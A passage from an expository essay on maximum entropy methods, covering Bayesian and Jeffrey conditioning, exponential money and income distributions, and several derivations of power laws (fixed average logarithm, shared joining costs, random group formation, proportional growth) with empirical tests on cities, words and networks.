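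Every larger space involves a prior over averages, but the one Skyrms needs, unlike some others, does not let us learn from experience. It makes all sequences equally probable, so a thousand sixes in a row leave the probability of another six at 1/6. Conditioning on their average changes the probabilities for those thousand throws, but not for the next one. To get 0.478 for the next throw, we must condition on the average of a long series that includes it, whereas Jaynes gave the average of past throws and asked about the next. A uniform prior over biases also starts with 1/6 for each face, but it lets past throws change the probabilities of future ones.

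### Conditioning as a special case

Ariel Caticha and Adom Giffin argue the reverse of Skyrms's claim. In *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (2021), Caticha presents minimizing relative entropy as a general way to revise probabilities, with both Jaynes's method and Bayes' rule as special cases.

Bayes' rule can be derived by minimizing relative entropy. Let q(x, θ) be our original joint distribution for data x and an unknown quantity θ. The relative entropy of a new distribution p(x, θ) with respect to q is the sum of two parts. The first compares the new and old distributions of x. The second compares the new and old distributions of θ given x, averaged over the new distribution of x. If we observe the value x′, the constraint is that x′ has probability one, which fixes the first part. The second part can't be negative, and it is zero if we keep the original distribution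 of θ given x′. The new distribution of θ is therefore q(θ | x′), as Bayes' rule requires.

The same method covers cases where we become more confident of an event without becoming certain. If poor light leaves us 80 percent sure that a throw was even, the even faces share a probability of 0.8 and the odd faces share 0.2, with each group keeping its old proportions. This rule is known as Jeffrey conditioning. So there is no general contradiction between entropy and Bayes' theorem. Davis (2015), in *Exponential Family Models from Bayes' Theorem under Expectation Constraints*, also argues that the two agree, deriving the exponential form by Bayesian updating without using entropy. But he takes expected values as the evidence, so his derivation starts after the constraint rule has been applied.

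A general method still needs the right constraints. Suppose we use Jaynes's probabilities for the die with a mean of 4.5, then learn that the latest throw was even. Conditioning gives 0.134, 0.279 and 0.587 for faces 2, 4 and 6, with a mean of 4.9. If we learn instead that the die can show only even numbers and that its mean is still 4.5, both constraints apply at once, and the probabilities are 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466. Both answers are correct, because the first concerns a particular throw and the second concerns the die.

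The average of past throws is also a fact about particular throws. If we apply Caticha's method to the joint distribution of the throws and the die's biases, with a uniform prior over biases, it treats the average as data and reproduces the Bayesian solution.

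## Power laws from a fixed average logarithm

The choice of which average to fix matters most for quantities that vary enormously in size. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, according to Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports that New York had 8.00 million in the same census, which is nearly a thousand times the average. The tallest adults, by contrast, are at most about twice the average height.

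If we knew only the average population, the maximum-entropy distribution would be almost exactly exponential. The probability that a given place has more than 8 million inhabitants, as New York does, would then be about 10⁻⁴²².

### Heavy tails

A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. The best-known kind is the power law, in which the probability of size x is proportional to x^(−z) for some fixed exponent z. (For continuous quantities, this applies to the density.)

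Under a power law, doubling a value divides the density by the same factor wherever we start. Frank (2009), in *The Common Patterns of Nature*, illustrates this with wealth. If z is 2, the density at $1 million is four times the density at $2 million, and the density at $10 million is four times the density at $20 million. Under an exponential distribution, adding a fixed amount divides the density by the same factor wherever we start, so doubling lowers the density only slightly for small fortunes but greatly for large ones.

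Word counts are just as uneven as city sizes. In *From Boltzmann to Zipf through Shannon and Jaynes*, Corral and García del Muro (2019) used more than 40,000 English books containing about 2 billion words of text and 2.27 million different words, so each different word occurs about 890 times on average. After they removed every word that occurred fewer than 10,000 times, along with Roman numerals and words with unusual characters, the 11,042 different words that remained were half a percent of the vocabulary but made up 93 percent of the text.

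Real data rarely follow a power law all the way down. Clauset and colleagues note that it usually holds only above some minimum size.

### Money as a test case

Money is a good test of the exponential prediction because we have reason to think its average is fixed. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, point out that people can pass money to one another but can't make it. In a closed economy, the total therefore stays the same, like the energy of an isolated gas, and so does the average per person. If nobody can go into debt, the maximum-entropy distribution of money is exponential, and the average amount corresponds to temperature.

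Drăgulescu and Yakovenko checked this with a simulation in which all agents start with the same amount of money. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, chooses one as the loser, and moves some money from the loser to the winner, unless the loser can't afford it. The amounts spread out, the entropy rises, and the distribution settles into an exponential. This happened whether the payment was one unit, a random fraction of the pair's average or a random fraction of everyone's average. It also happened when they added firms that borrow, hire and sell. When agents could go up to 800 into debt and the average was 1,000, the distribution was still exponential, but it started at −800. Its temperature rose from 1,000 to 1,800, which made the agents more unequal.

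The result follows from counting the ways to divide the money among the agents. When every payment is one unit, each transaction is as probable as its reverse, so in the long run every division occurs equally often. In nearly all of them, the distribution of money is close to exponential.

The prediction fails if the loser pays a fixed fraction of their own money. Suppose two agents have 90 each and the loser pays a third, which leaves them with 60 and 120. If the richer one then loses, they pay 40 and the two end up with 100 and 80, so the second transaction hasn't undone the first. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko found that the distribution under this rule drops to zero for the poorest agents, where the exponential has its peak. Both rules conserve the total and have the same average, so someone who knows only the average will predict an exponential for both. They will be wrong about this one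 because the way agents trade acts as a further constraint.

### What income data show

An exponential distribution leaves little room for great fortunes. Among 330 million agents, the richest would typically have only about 20 times the average.

In a second paper, *Exponential and power-law probability distributions of wealth and income* (2001), Drăgulescu and Yakovenko used data on income and wealth because they couldn't find any on how much money people hold. In Britain and the United States, an exponential fitted about 95 percent of incomes and a power law fitted the rest. The distribution of British wealth in 1996 had a similar shape, changing from an exponential to a power law at about £100,000.

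Ludwig and Yakovenko (2021), in *Physics-inspired analysis of the two-class income distribution*, found the same pattern in 36 years of American tax returns. In 2018 the exponential part had a mean of $57,000 and covered about 96 percent of people. Above roughly $185,000, the share of people with more than a given income was proportional to that income raised to the power −1.42, so the density was proportional to income raised to the power −2.42. The top 4 percent received 34 percent of all income.

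The mean of all incomes that year was $78,000. Someone who knew only this number and maximized entropy would expect 9 percent of people to earn more than $185,000, about twice the true share. They would also expect about 3 people in a million to earn more than $1 million, while the fitted power law predicts more than 3,500 in a million.

Vilfredo Pareto proposed a power law for incomes in 1897. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) recounts a long dispute over how well it fits, but *World personal income distribution evolution measured by purchasing power parity exchange rates* (2025) reports a consensus that it describes the richest group. There is no such consensus about the remaining incomes. The same paper reports that exponential, log-normal and gamma distributions can all fit the bulk of incomes, and *A New Model for the Income Distribution* (2026) describes low incomes as log-normal.

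These curves differ most for the poorest people. An exponential density is highest at zero, while a log-normal one falls to zero there. Data on the poorest are also the weakest. The British tax figures in the 2001 paper omitted people below the reporting threshold, about a quarter of the total, and Drăgulescu and Yakovenko filled the gap by extending the exponential. Yakovenko (2023), in *Statistical Physics Perspective on Economic Inequality*, reports an exponential middle range in 67 countries, from graphs that leave out both the lowest incomes and the top tail. Some fits also use very few points. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) fits British wealth with an exponential through seven points and a power law through five.

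Even a perfectly exponential income distribution wouldn't confirm the argument about money, because income isn't conserved. Ludwig and Yakovenko instead explain the distribution by assuming that wages rise and fall by amounts that don't depend on the wage, which leads to an exponential, and that investment income changes by percentages, which leads to a power law. Nachtrieb (2026), in *Statistical Mechanics of Household Income and Wealth*, does apply maximum entropy, but to the wages within each firm, with the firm's mean wage as the only constraint. Mean wages depend only weakly on firm size, so combining the firms still gives something close to an exponential. The calculation uses no other information about a firm, such as whether it has a pay scale.

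### Fixing the average logarithm

None of this produces a heavy tail from maximum entropy, since a fixed mean always leads to an exponential. One way out is to fix a different average. (Another is to replace Shannon's entropy.)

Visser (2012), in *Zipf's law, power laws, and maximum entropy*, fixes the average of ln n, where n can be any whole number from 1 up. In the general formula, f(n) is then ln n. If we write z for the multiplier,

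p(n) = exp(−z ln n)/Z = n^(−z)/ζ(z), with ζ(z) = 1 + 2^(−z) + 3^(−z) + …

This is a power law whose exponent is the multiplier. The partition function ζ(z) is the Riemann zeta function, which is finite only when z is above 1. As usual, the constraint determines the multiplier:

average of ln n = −d ln ζ(z)/dz.

For example, an average logarithm of 0.570 gives z = 2 and probabilities of 0.608, 0.152 and 0.068 for sizes 1, 2 and 3. The average is about 9.4 at z = 1.1 and grows without limit as z approaches 1, so every positive average corresponds to exactly one exponent above 1. Fixing the average logarithm is the same as fixing the geometric mean, which is e raised to that average.

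Visser offered this as a simplification of the model that *Zipf's law unzipped* (2011) had applied to city sizes, family names and word counts. That model minimizes a more complicated quantity, but Visser showed that this quantity equals the average logarithm minus the entropy, plus a constant.

### Zipf's law and cutoffs

Zipf's law, with p(n) proportional to 1/n, is the case z = 1. This derivation can approach that case but not reach it, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. The sum passes 7.48 after a thousand terms and 14.39 after a million. Whatever positive probability we give to n = 1, the total probability eventually exceeds one.

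A largest size N solves the problem, because the sum then has only N terms. With N = 1,000, p(1) is 1/7.485, or 0.134. But a finite sum also permits every other exponent, including zero and negative ones. Zipf's law follows only if the average logarithm happens to be 3.178, and an average of 5.912 would give the uniform distribution. The derivation therefore doesn't favor Zipf's law over any other power law. (Visser estimates N as the square of the geometric mean. In this example the square is only 576, and for large N the estimate is too small by a factor of about 1.8.)

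Linguists usually use "Zipf's law" for a different rule, about ranks, in which the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. Corral and García del Muro explain that this corresponds to an exponent close to 2 when n is the number of times a word occurs. If a word's count is proportional to 1/rank, the number of words that occur at least n times is proportional to 1/n, so the number that occur exactly n times falls roughly as 1/n². Because the sum of 1/n² over all n is finite, this distribution can be normalized without setting a largest size.

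A gentler way to limit the sizes is to fix the mean of n as well as the mean of ln n. There is then a second multiplier, λ, and

p(n) ∝ n^(−z) exp(−λn).

The exponential factor is called a cutoff. If λ is 0.001, the cutoff lowers the probability by 1 percent at n = 10, by 63 percent at n = 1,000, and by a factor of 22,000 at n = 10,000. The distribution looks like a power law for small sizes and like an exponential for large ones. With a cutoff the sum is finite for every z, so z = 1 is possible even if sizes have no upper limit.

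### A continuous example

Suppose x can be any number from 1 up, with uniform starting weights, and the average of ln x is 0.8. The density is (z − 1)x^(−z), and its average logarithm is 1/(z − 1). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives z = 2.25. The mean of x is (z − 1)/(z − 2) = 1.25/0.25 = 5.

We can compare this with the exponential distribution that has the same minimum and the same mean:

| Probability that x exceeds | Average logarithm fixed at 0.8 | Mean fixed at 5 |
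|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ |

Up to 10, the exponential gives higher probabilities than the power law. Beyond that, its probabilities fall much faster, and it puts the chance of exceeding 100 at about 2 in 100 billion, compared with 3 in 1,000 for the power law. Two analysts with the same data could reach these different answers if one fixed the average of x and the other fixed the average of ln x.

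Constraining the mean as well as the average logarithm would still give the power law, because its mean already equals the measured value of 5. A measured mean of 4 would add a cutoff, while a mean of 6 would leave the problem with no solution, as happened when the variance was too large for a positive quantity with a known mean.

The choice of reference measure caused serious problems for the square tiles, but it doesn't here. Frank gives x starting weights of 1/x instead of uniform ones. This changes the multiplier from 2.25 to 1.25 but not the distribution, because 1/x is itself a power of x.

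Maximum likelihood gives the same exponent. The formula in Clauset and colleagues is 1 plus the reciprocal of the average of ln(x/minimum). Here the average is 0.8, so the exponent is 1 + 1/0.8 = 2.25.

### Deriving anything from a suitable constraint

Maximum entropy can produce any distribution if we are free to choose the constraint. Suppose a restaurant's sales are 70 percent burgers, 10 percent chicken and 20 percent fish. The surprises of these meals, −ln p, are 0.357, 2.303 and 1.609, and their average, weighted by sales, is 0.802. If we treat these three numbers as the values of a quantity f and fix its average at 0.802, the maximum-entropy distribution is again 70, 10 and 20 percent. This doesn't explain what the customers eat, because we calculated f from the sales themselves.

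We can derive any distribution q with no zero probabilities from maximum entropy by choosing the constraint to fit it. If we fix the average of −ln q(x) at its value under q, the solution is proportional to q(x)^λ, and setting λ = 1 satisfies the constraint and returns q. For a power law, −ln q(x) is z ln x plus a constant, so fixing its average amounts to fixing the average of ln x. This is Visser's constraint, and someone who wanted a power law would arrive at it by working backwards.

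Brouers, Sotolongo-Costa and Weron, in *Burr, Lévy, Tsallis*, say that most of the distributions used in the natural and social sciences can be formally derived in this way. Their list of functions to average includes x, x², ln x, (ln x)² and exp(−x). All three candidates for the bulk of incomes can be derived from functions on this list, so a maximum entropy derivation will exist whichever one the data eventually favor. A fixed mean gives the exponential, a fixed mean and average logarithm give the gamma, and fixed averages of ln x and (ln x)² give the log-normal.

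Visser wrote down a general model with any number of constraints and warned that "it can 'explain' almost anything, and so can predict almost nothing." He meant this as a reason to prefer a single simple constraint, but being free to choose that constraint after seeing the data causes the same problem.

*Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* adds that constraining the average of a distribution's own logarithm gives the right distribution but generally the wrong family. For American incomes, fixing the average logarithm of the fitted 2018 curve gives that curve back, but the other members of the family are its powers. Raising the curve to the power 1.1 changes the tail exponent from 2.42 to 2.66 and lowers the mean of the exponential part from $57,000 to about $52,000. In the tax data, however, the tail exponent fell substantially between 1983 and 2000, while the mean of the exponential part stayed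 about the same after inflation. A pure power law avoids this difficulty because any power of it is another power law. Visser's constraint therefore gives the right family, unlike the restaurant's constraint, but it doesn't explain why city sizes should belong to that family.

### Whether the logarithm is a natural choice

Visser defends fixing the average logarithm by noting that people measure many things on logarithmic scales, including earthquakes, sound, acidity and the brightness of stars. Our senses may respond to logarithms because the world is full of power laws, or we may notice power laws because of how our senses work. He thinks maximum entropy can ignore which explanation is right, since it only needs the average logarithm. But a logarithmic scale is useful for any quantity with a wide range, and using one doesn't show that the average logarithm is all we know.

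Frank argues that many small processes combine to produce the patterns we see, and that most of their details cancel out, leaving only a little information. If that information concerns differences, such as the time between two events, the average summarizes it and the distribution is exponential. If it concerns ratios, the natural measure is the logarithm, and fixing its average gives a power law.

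This is a good reason to work with ln x, but a weaker reason to fix only its average. If the variance of ln x is also fixed, the distribution is log-normal, which is just as natural for ratios. Choosing between a power law and a log-normal requires knowing something about the processes that generate x.

Corral and García del Muro find the physical meaning of a fixed geometric mean "difficult to justify". Unlike energy, the sum of the logarithms isn't conserved, so nothing as simple as a conservation law can fix their average. When 100 people move from a city of a million to a town of 1,000, for example, the total population stays the same, but the logarithm of the town's population rises by 0.095 and the city's falls by only 0.0001.

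For words, they tried constraints that don't mention logarithms or word counts. Following a method that Greg Stephens and William Bialek proposed in 2010, they measured how often each pair of letters occurs at each pair of positions in words of up to six letters, and maximized the entropy of whole words given those frequencies. The resulting probabilities follow a power law over part of their range, although those of individual words are often far off. This is better evidence than a fixed average logarithm, because nobody put the power law in. It isn't as impressive as it sounds, though, since the model used 5,092 nonzero pair frequencies and the collection had only 5,081 different words of that length. (The model also had to assign probabilities to more than 300 million other strings of letters.)

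A convincing derivation would start from a process that makes the average logarithm the relevant quantity. Rostovtsev, in *On a geometric mean and power-law statistical distributions*, looks for such a process in growth proportional to size. *Power-law distribution functions derived from maximum entropy and a symmetry relationship* (2011) notes that Benoit Mandelbrot had justified the constraint for words by the information they carry.

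## Power laws from shared costs and proportional growth

Peterson, Dixit and Dill (2013), in *A maximum entropy framework for non-exponential distributions*, use the example of telephones to introduce a constraint on costs. Making the first telephone requires building a factory, and its owner has nobody to call. The second costs less to make and is more useful, and the third is better still. Adding up costs that fall in this way as a group grows gives a logarithm of its size, so there is no need to assume separately that the average logarithm of size is fixed.

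### A joining cost that members share

Let μₖ be the net cost, meaning cost minus benefit, of joining a community that already has k members. A newcomer faces an intrinsic cost μ₀, but each existing member takes over an amount μₖ/k₀. So

μₖ = μ₀ − kμₖ/k₀, which rearranges to μₖ = μ₀k₀/(k + k₀).

The number k₀ determines how much of the cost the members share. If k₀ is 1, each member contributes as much as the newcomer pays, so with an intrinsic cost of 150, the buyer of the second telephone pays 75 and the buyer of the third pays 50. If k₀ is infinite, every newcomer pays the full intrinsic cost μ₀.

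Assembling a community of size k requires k − 1 joinings, with a total cost of

wₖ = μ₀k₀ (1/(1 + k₀) + 1/(2 + k₀) + … + 1/(k − 1 + k₀)).

For large k, this sum of reciprocals is close to ln(k + k₀ − ½) plus a constant. Fixing the average total cost and maximizing Shannon's entropy gives probabilities proportional to exp(−λwₖ). Peterson and his coauthors absorb the multiplier λ into μ₀, so for large communities

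pₖ ∝ (k + k₀ − ½)^(−μ₀k₀).

This is a power law with exponent μ₀k₀. Without sharing, wₖ is proportional to k − 1 and the distribution is exponential.

If μ₀ = 2 and k₀ = 1, a community of 10 is 0.021 times as probable as a community of one, and a community of 100 is 0.00023 times as probable. Without cost sharing, these ratios would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸⁶.

If a newcomer incurs a cost for each existing member, μₖ grows in proportion to k. The distribution then has a tail like a Gaussian's, so large communities are rarer than under an exponential distribution.

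### The fits to 13 data sets

Peterson and colleagues fitted their formula to 13 data sets, over the whole range of sizes, not only the tail. Nine of the data sets are below.

| Data set | Sample size | μ₀ | k₀ | Tail exponent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of GitHub software projects | 120,866 | 9 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Edits by Wikipedia users | 21,607 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.79 |
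| Words in *Moby Dick* | 18,855 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.56 |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 9,101 | 2.1 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Facebook wall posts | 10,082 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 0.99 |
| Protein interactions in flies | 878 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Neighbouring words in a Spanish book | 11,018 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| Friendships on a pet-owners' site | 1,858 | 0.21 | 15 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Replies on the news site Digg | 16,844 | 0.68 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 0.05 |

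To get a p-value, they simulated 1,000 data sets from the fitted formula and refitted the formula to each one. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets that lie further from their own best fit than the real data do from theirs, so a low value counts against the formula.

Peterson and colleagues call a fit good if p is above 0.05, and they credit this threshold to Clauset, Shalizi and Newman. But Clauset and colleagues reject a distribution when p is 0.1 or less, and describe 0.05 as the more lenient rule. By their standard the last three rows fail. (With 1,000 simulations, a p-value is accurate only to within about 0.016, so 0.09 is too close to call.)

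Ten good fits out of 13 is still a respectable result for a two-parameter formula, but both parameters came from the data. If we knew k₀, the average cost alone would determine the distribution. Peterson and colleagues had no model for calculating k₀, so they describe this part of their work as simple curve-fitting.

The fits also can't show that the joining cost is real. We can give any distribution without zero probabilities a joining cost by setting μₖ = ln(pₖ/pₖ₊₁). For a pure power law with exponent 2, the cost is 1.39 for joining a community of one and 0.19 for joining a community of ten. To this extent, a falling joining cost is another way of describing a heavy tail. A falling cost is plausible for software projects, because larger projects are easier to find and offer more collaborators. It is much less plausible for terrorist attacks, where the "community" consists of the people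 killed in one attack. Perhaps each further death takes an attacker less effort, but that would need separate evidence.

### Random group formation

In *Zipf's law unzipped*, Seung Ki Baek, Sebastian Bernhardsson and Petter Minnhagen use a different kind of cost, the information needed to find someone. They call their model random group formation. Suppose M people live in N towns, and a town of size k has k addresses. If we know nothing about why people live where they do, a person is equally likely to be at any address. If we then learn that the person's town has k inhabitants, and there are N(k) towns of that size, the person could be at any of kN(k) addresses, and finding the right one takes ln(kN(k)) units of information.

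Baek and his coauthors choose the distribution of town sizes that minimizes the average of this quantity for the given M and N. (Their average counts every town once. Counting every person once would give a different distribution, without an exponential cutoff.)

Visser's simplification of this cost takes one step. If P(k) = N(k)/N is the share of towns with size k, then ln(kN(k)) = ln k + ln N + ln P(k), and the average is

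(average of ln k) + ln N − (entropy of P).

Since ln N is constant, minimizing the cost means making the entropy large and the average logarithm small. We can also read this as minimizing relative entropy with starting weights of 1/k, the weights that Jaynes recommended for a quantity of unknown scale. With the mean size fixed at M/N, the result is

P(k) ∝ exp(−bk)/k.

With the equal addresses as the reference measure, the power of k is always 1. Most real data fall more steeply. Baek and his coauthors therefore suppose that unknown influences have lowered the entropy, and they add its value as another constraint. This turns 1/k into 1/k^γ, with γ free to vary. Since they don't know the entropy in advance, they infer its effect from the size of the largest town. The number of people, the number of towns and the population of the largest town then determine the whole curve.

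They applied this to six data sets: American counties, French communes, American and Korean family names, and the words in the novels of Thomas Hardy and Herman Melville. The curves follow the data closely on their graphs, with γ ranging from 1.08 for Korean names to 1.98 for French communes. They insist that these are predictions, not fits. This is partly justified, because they never used the middle of the distribution. But they set the curve's two adjustable parameters, b and γ, using the mean and the maximum of the same data.

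Relying on the maximum also makes γ sensitive to a single entry. For the French communes, γ is 1.98 because Marseille, the largest commune in the list, has about 850,000 inhabitants. If Marseille had 250,000, γ would be 1.67. The list evidently left out Paris, which has more than two million inhabitants and would have made γ larger still.

In the most impressive test, Baek and his coauthors randomly removed 99 percent of the words from Hardy's novels. About 13,000 words remained, including 3,170 distinct words and 742 occurrences of "the". These totals raise the predicted γ from 1.66 to 1.97, and the new curve also describes the reduced text well, although its entropy is 1.65 compared with 1.49 for the text. A theory with one universal exponent for word counts would not have predicted this change.

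*Maximum Entropy, Word-Frequency, Chinese Characters, and Multiple Meanings* (2014) points out that the same formula can produce an exponential, a power law, a nearly Gaussian hump and everything in between. This flexibility makes the model widely applicable but also makes a good fit less surprising.

### Growth in proportion to size

The weights of 1/k can also come from the way groups grow. Suppose each city's population changes by a random percentage that doesn't depend on its size. The logarithm of the population then moves in random steps that don't depend on size either. Hernando and Plastino (2012), in *Variational Principle underlying Scale Invariant Social Systems*, conclude that the starting weights should be uniform in the logarithm, which again gives a population of x a weight of 1/x.

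The distribution still depends on the constraints, and Hernando and Plastino give three cases:

| Constraint | Distribution | Example | Correlation of growth with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | log-normal, widening over time | places in Florida | 0.027 |
| Smallest and largest size | proportional to 1/x | Marshall Islands | 0.00009 |
| Average of ln x | power law | 150 largest US metropolitan areas | 0.016 |

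In all three places, growth is almost unrelated to size, as the theory requires. But the same kind of growth accompanies three different distributions, so proportional growth alone can't explain a power law. The explanation has to come from the constraint, and the argument for each constraint is loose. For the Marshall Islands, Hernando and Plastino point to the limited land area. For the metropolitan areas, they compare the cities to a gas that can exchange particles freely with its surroundings.

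They also check the third constraint directly. If the exponent is 2, dividing each of the 150 populations by the smallest and adding up the logarithms of these ratios should give 150. The sums were 145.7 in 1990, 150.8 in 2000 and 154.9 in 2010. By the maximum-likelihood formula, these sums are equivalent to exponents of 2.03, 1.99 and 1.97, so the check only repeats the observation that the exponent is close to 2 and doesn't separately confirm a conservation law.

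Simulations in *Zipf's law unzipped* show that the exponent of the power law depends on exactly how group sizes change. If a group's size is equally likely to be multiplied by 10/9 or 9/10, its logarithm doesn't drift up or down, and with a minimum and maximum size the distribution settles at 1/x. If the size is instead equally likely to rise or fall by 10 percent, the average change is zero, but the logarithm drifts downward because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. With a minimum size to stop the fall, the distribution settles at 1/x². Baek and his coauthors conclude that 1/x² has little to do with growth, since the groups in this simulation don't grow on average.

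### Spanish towns and elections

A stronger test uses growth data to predict the distribution of sizes. In *The workings of the Maximum Entropy Principle in collective human behavior*, Hernando and colleagues (2012) studied about 8,000 municipalities in Spain's 50 provinces from 1996 to 2010. With starting weights of 1/x, where x is a municipality's population, and a fixed total population, maximum entropy gives exp(−λx)/x, the same curve that random group formation gives before its extra constraint is added. In Alicante province, the correlation between growth and size was only 0.16. The populations of its 141 municipalities all fell within the range expected from chance, although only the minimum size, 125 people, was fitted.

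In other provinces, growth depends on size, and the correlation reaches 0.57 in Lugo. Hernando and colleagues allow for this by making growth proportional to x^q. If q is above 1, larger towns grow by larger percentages, as they do when people leave villages for cities. The starting weights and the power-law part of the distribution both become 1/x^q.

This gives two ways to estimate q, one from how towns grew and the other from how large they are. The two sets of estimates have a correlation of 0.97, and one is on average about 0.85 times the other. The fitting did not require them to agree, so their agreement is the best evidence for any of these models.

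This evidence is imperfect, though. Hernando and colleagues often left out the provincial capital, and sometimes a few other large towns or very small villages. They found no satisfactory fit for Salamanca, Orense and Zamora, and in some provinces the growth data were too noisy to give a reliable q. The growth data still support the starting weights, but Hernando and colleagues had no explanation for the value of q in any province.

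The results for elections are weaker. Hernando, Vesperinas and Plastino (2009), in *Fisher-information and the thermodynamics of scale-invariant systems*, compared the votes for parties in Spain's 2008 general election with a 1/x distribution. They derived this distribution by minimizing Fisher information, which measures how steeply a distribution changes, rather than by maximizing Shannon's entropy. Much of the ranked list fitted with a correlation of 0.998, but the largest parties didn't follow the curve, and neither did the British results of 2005. They suggest this is because parties compete, while the theory treats them as independent. The later work on Spanish towns does fit the British election, but with a more flexible formula.

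Correlations this high are weaker evidence for a curve than they seem, because the data are sorted from largest to smallest. Any reasonable curve also decreases, so it will correlate strongly with the data even if it is wrong. For the Marshall Islands, the 1/x distribution had a correlation of 0.991, and the log-normal that Hernando and Plastino rejected had 0.979.

### Word frequencies from pairs of letters

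The letter-pair model described earlier needs no assumption about costs or growth, because its constraints are frequencies we can count. Corral and García del Muro pad shorter words with blanks at the end so that every word has six positions, which form 15 pairs. Each pair of letters contributes a factor to the word's probability. For "cat", one factor comes from having "c" in position 1 and "a" in position 2, and another from having "c" in position 1 and "t" in position 3.

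The six most common words in the model are "the", "of", "and", "to", "a" and "in", in the same order as in the books. The power-law ranges of the two distributions have similar exponents, 0.89 and 0.81 for the share of words above a given frequency. The two curves begin to separate after about the first ten words, and the errors for individual words can be very large. Some ordinary words get extremely low probabilities, while "whe", which isn't in the collection, ranks 40th.

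The entropy is 9.90 bits in the model and 8.35 bits in the books, equivalent to an even choice among about 960 words and about 330 words, respectively. The difference measures what the letter pairs leave out, including spelling rules that involve three or more letters and the meanings of words.

The power law may arise partly because the letter pairs already have very uneven frequencies, which vary by a factor of about 10,000 and partly follow power laws themselves. Corral and García del Muro also consider whether it comes from multiplying many factors. The logarithm of a word's probability is a sum of 15 terms, and such sums tend to have a bell-shaped distribution, which would make the probabilities log-normal. They think a log-normal distribution may fit words of intermediate frequency, but not the most common words, which follow the power law.

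### Other mechanisms with the same tails

In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert found power laws in three networks and attributed them to preferential attachment, the most famous rival explanation (Holme 2019, *Rare and everywhere*). In preferential attachment, a new member of the network links to an existing member with a probability proportional to the number of links the existing member already has. This also produces a power-law tail, without any constraint on an average.

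Herbert Simon proposed a similar process for words in 1955. At each step, a writer uses a new word with probability α, and otherwise repeats a word chosen at random from the text so far. The word counts follow a power law with exponent 1 + 1/(1 − α). In Hardy's novels, the number of distinct words is about 2.3 percent of the total word count, so α is 0.023 and the exponent should be 2.02. *Zipf's law unzipped* reports that the actual distribution falls more slowly, with an exponent γ of 1.66.

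Simon's process also fails a test that doesn't involve the distribution. Under this process, words that appear only once should be concentrated near the end of a book, because earlier words have had more chances to be repeated. In real books they are spread almost evenly. Such evidence is more useful for choosing between mechanisms than another good fit to the distribution. Preferential attachment and shared costs both make large groups attractive to newcomers, but preferential attachment also makes predictions about the order of events. The shared-cost model doesn't include time, so a record of who joined when can't test it in the same way.

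Corral and García del Muro list many other proposed explanations of Zipf's law, including random typing, least effort in communication and random walks on networks. They take the number of proposals as a sign of how controversial the law's origin is.

### How many power laws are there?

All these explanations assume that the data follow a power law. The traditional evidence is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values from each of a power law, a log-normal and an exponential, and all three graphs looked roughly straight. With so few values, their p-value test couldn't distinguish the three reliably either, though it could with larger samples.

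A high p-value also doesn't exclude other distributions. Clauset and colleagues therefore compare the probability of the data under two fitted distributions. If the ratio is far enough from 1 that chance is unlikely to explain it, the test favors the distribution that makes the data more probable. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive. The choice of distribution matters most for predicting very large events, because two curves that agree across the data can diverge for events much larger than any observed.

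*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) applied both tests to 928 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. A network is "scale-free" if the number of links per member follows a power law. Only 4 percent of the networks met the strictest definition, and 49 percent did not meet even the weakest definitions. The comparisons with other distributions gave the following results.

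| Alternative | Favors power law | Inconclusive | Favors alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 33% | 26% | 41% |
| Log-normal | 12% | 40% | 48% |
| Stretched exponential | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Power law with cutoff | – | 44% | 56% |

These figures are generous to the power law, because Broido and Clauset made each comparison only on the part of the data that a power law fits best. The last row is better news for random group formation, which predicts a cutoff, than for theories that predict a pure power law. (A pure power law can never win that comparison, since it is a special case of the other.)

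Critics replied that the definition was too narrow. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, allow any departure from a pure power law that leaves the tail exponent unchanged, and find that scale-free networks are not rare. The shared-cost formula would qualify under this definition because it departs from a power law only for small communities. *A Bayesian model for sparse graphs with flexible degree distribution* (2018) adds that a finite network can differ noticeably from a pure power law even if the process behind it is scale-free, so a strict test will tend to reject such a network. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compares networks with smaller random samples of themselves and finds that many change with size as scale-free networks should.

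The replies make a fair point about strict tests, but their drawback is that no finite network can clearly violate a definition that concerns only the extreme tail. The comparison with the log-normal is more relevant for explaining a particular data set, and the replies don't overturn that result. Broido and Clauset add that even a clear power law would be weak evidence for any one mechanism.

### Measuring the costs

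The shared-cost model would be much easier to test if someone measured the costs. Group sizes alone determine only the product of λ and the cost, not the cost itself. But the ratio of two costs doesn't depend on λ. For GitHub, k₀ is 0.21, so joining a project with one member should cost (10 + 0.21)/(1 + 0.21), or 8.4 times as much as joining a project with ten. For the pet-owners' site, where k₀ is 15, the ratio should be only 1.6. A researcher could compare these ratios with measurements such as the hours newcomers spend before a project accepts their first contribution, although the benefits of joining would be harder to measure. If the ratios were right, the average cost would then predict the distribution with no parameters left to fit. The model should also predict in advance how the distribution of sizes would change if the cost of joining small projects fell.

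Some later work refers to costs without measuring them separately. *Thermodynamics of firms' growth* tests proportional growth against ten years of data on Spanish firms, and interprets Zipf's law as a sign that creating and closing firms costs the economy nothing. This cost is a multiplier inferred from the distribution of firm sizes, not the price of registering a company or paying off its debts.

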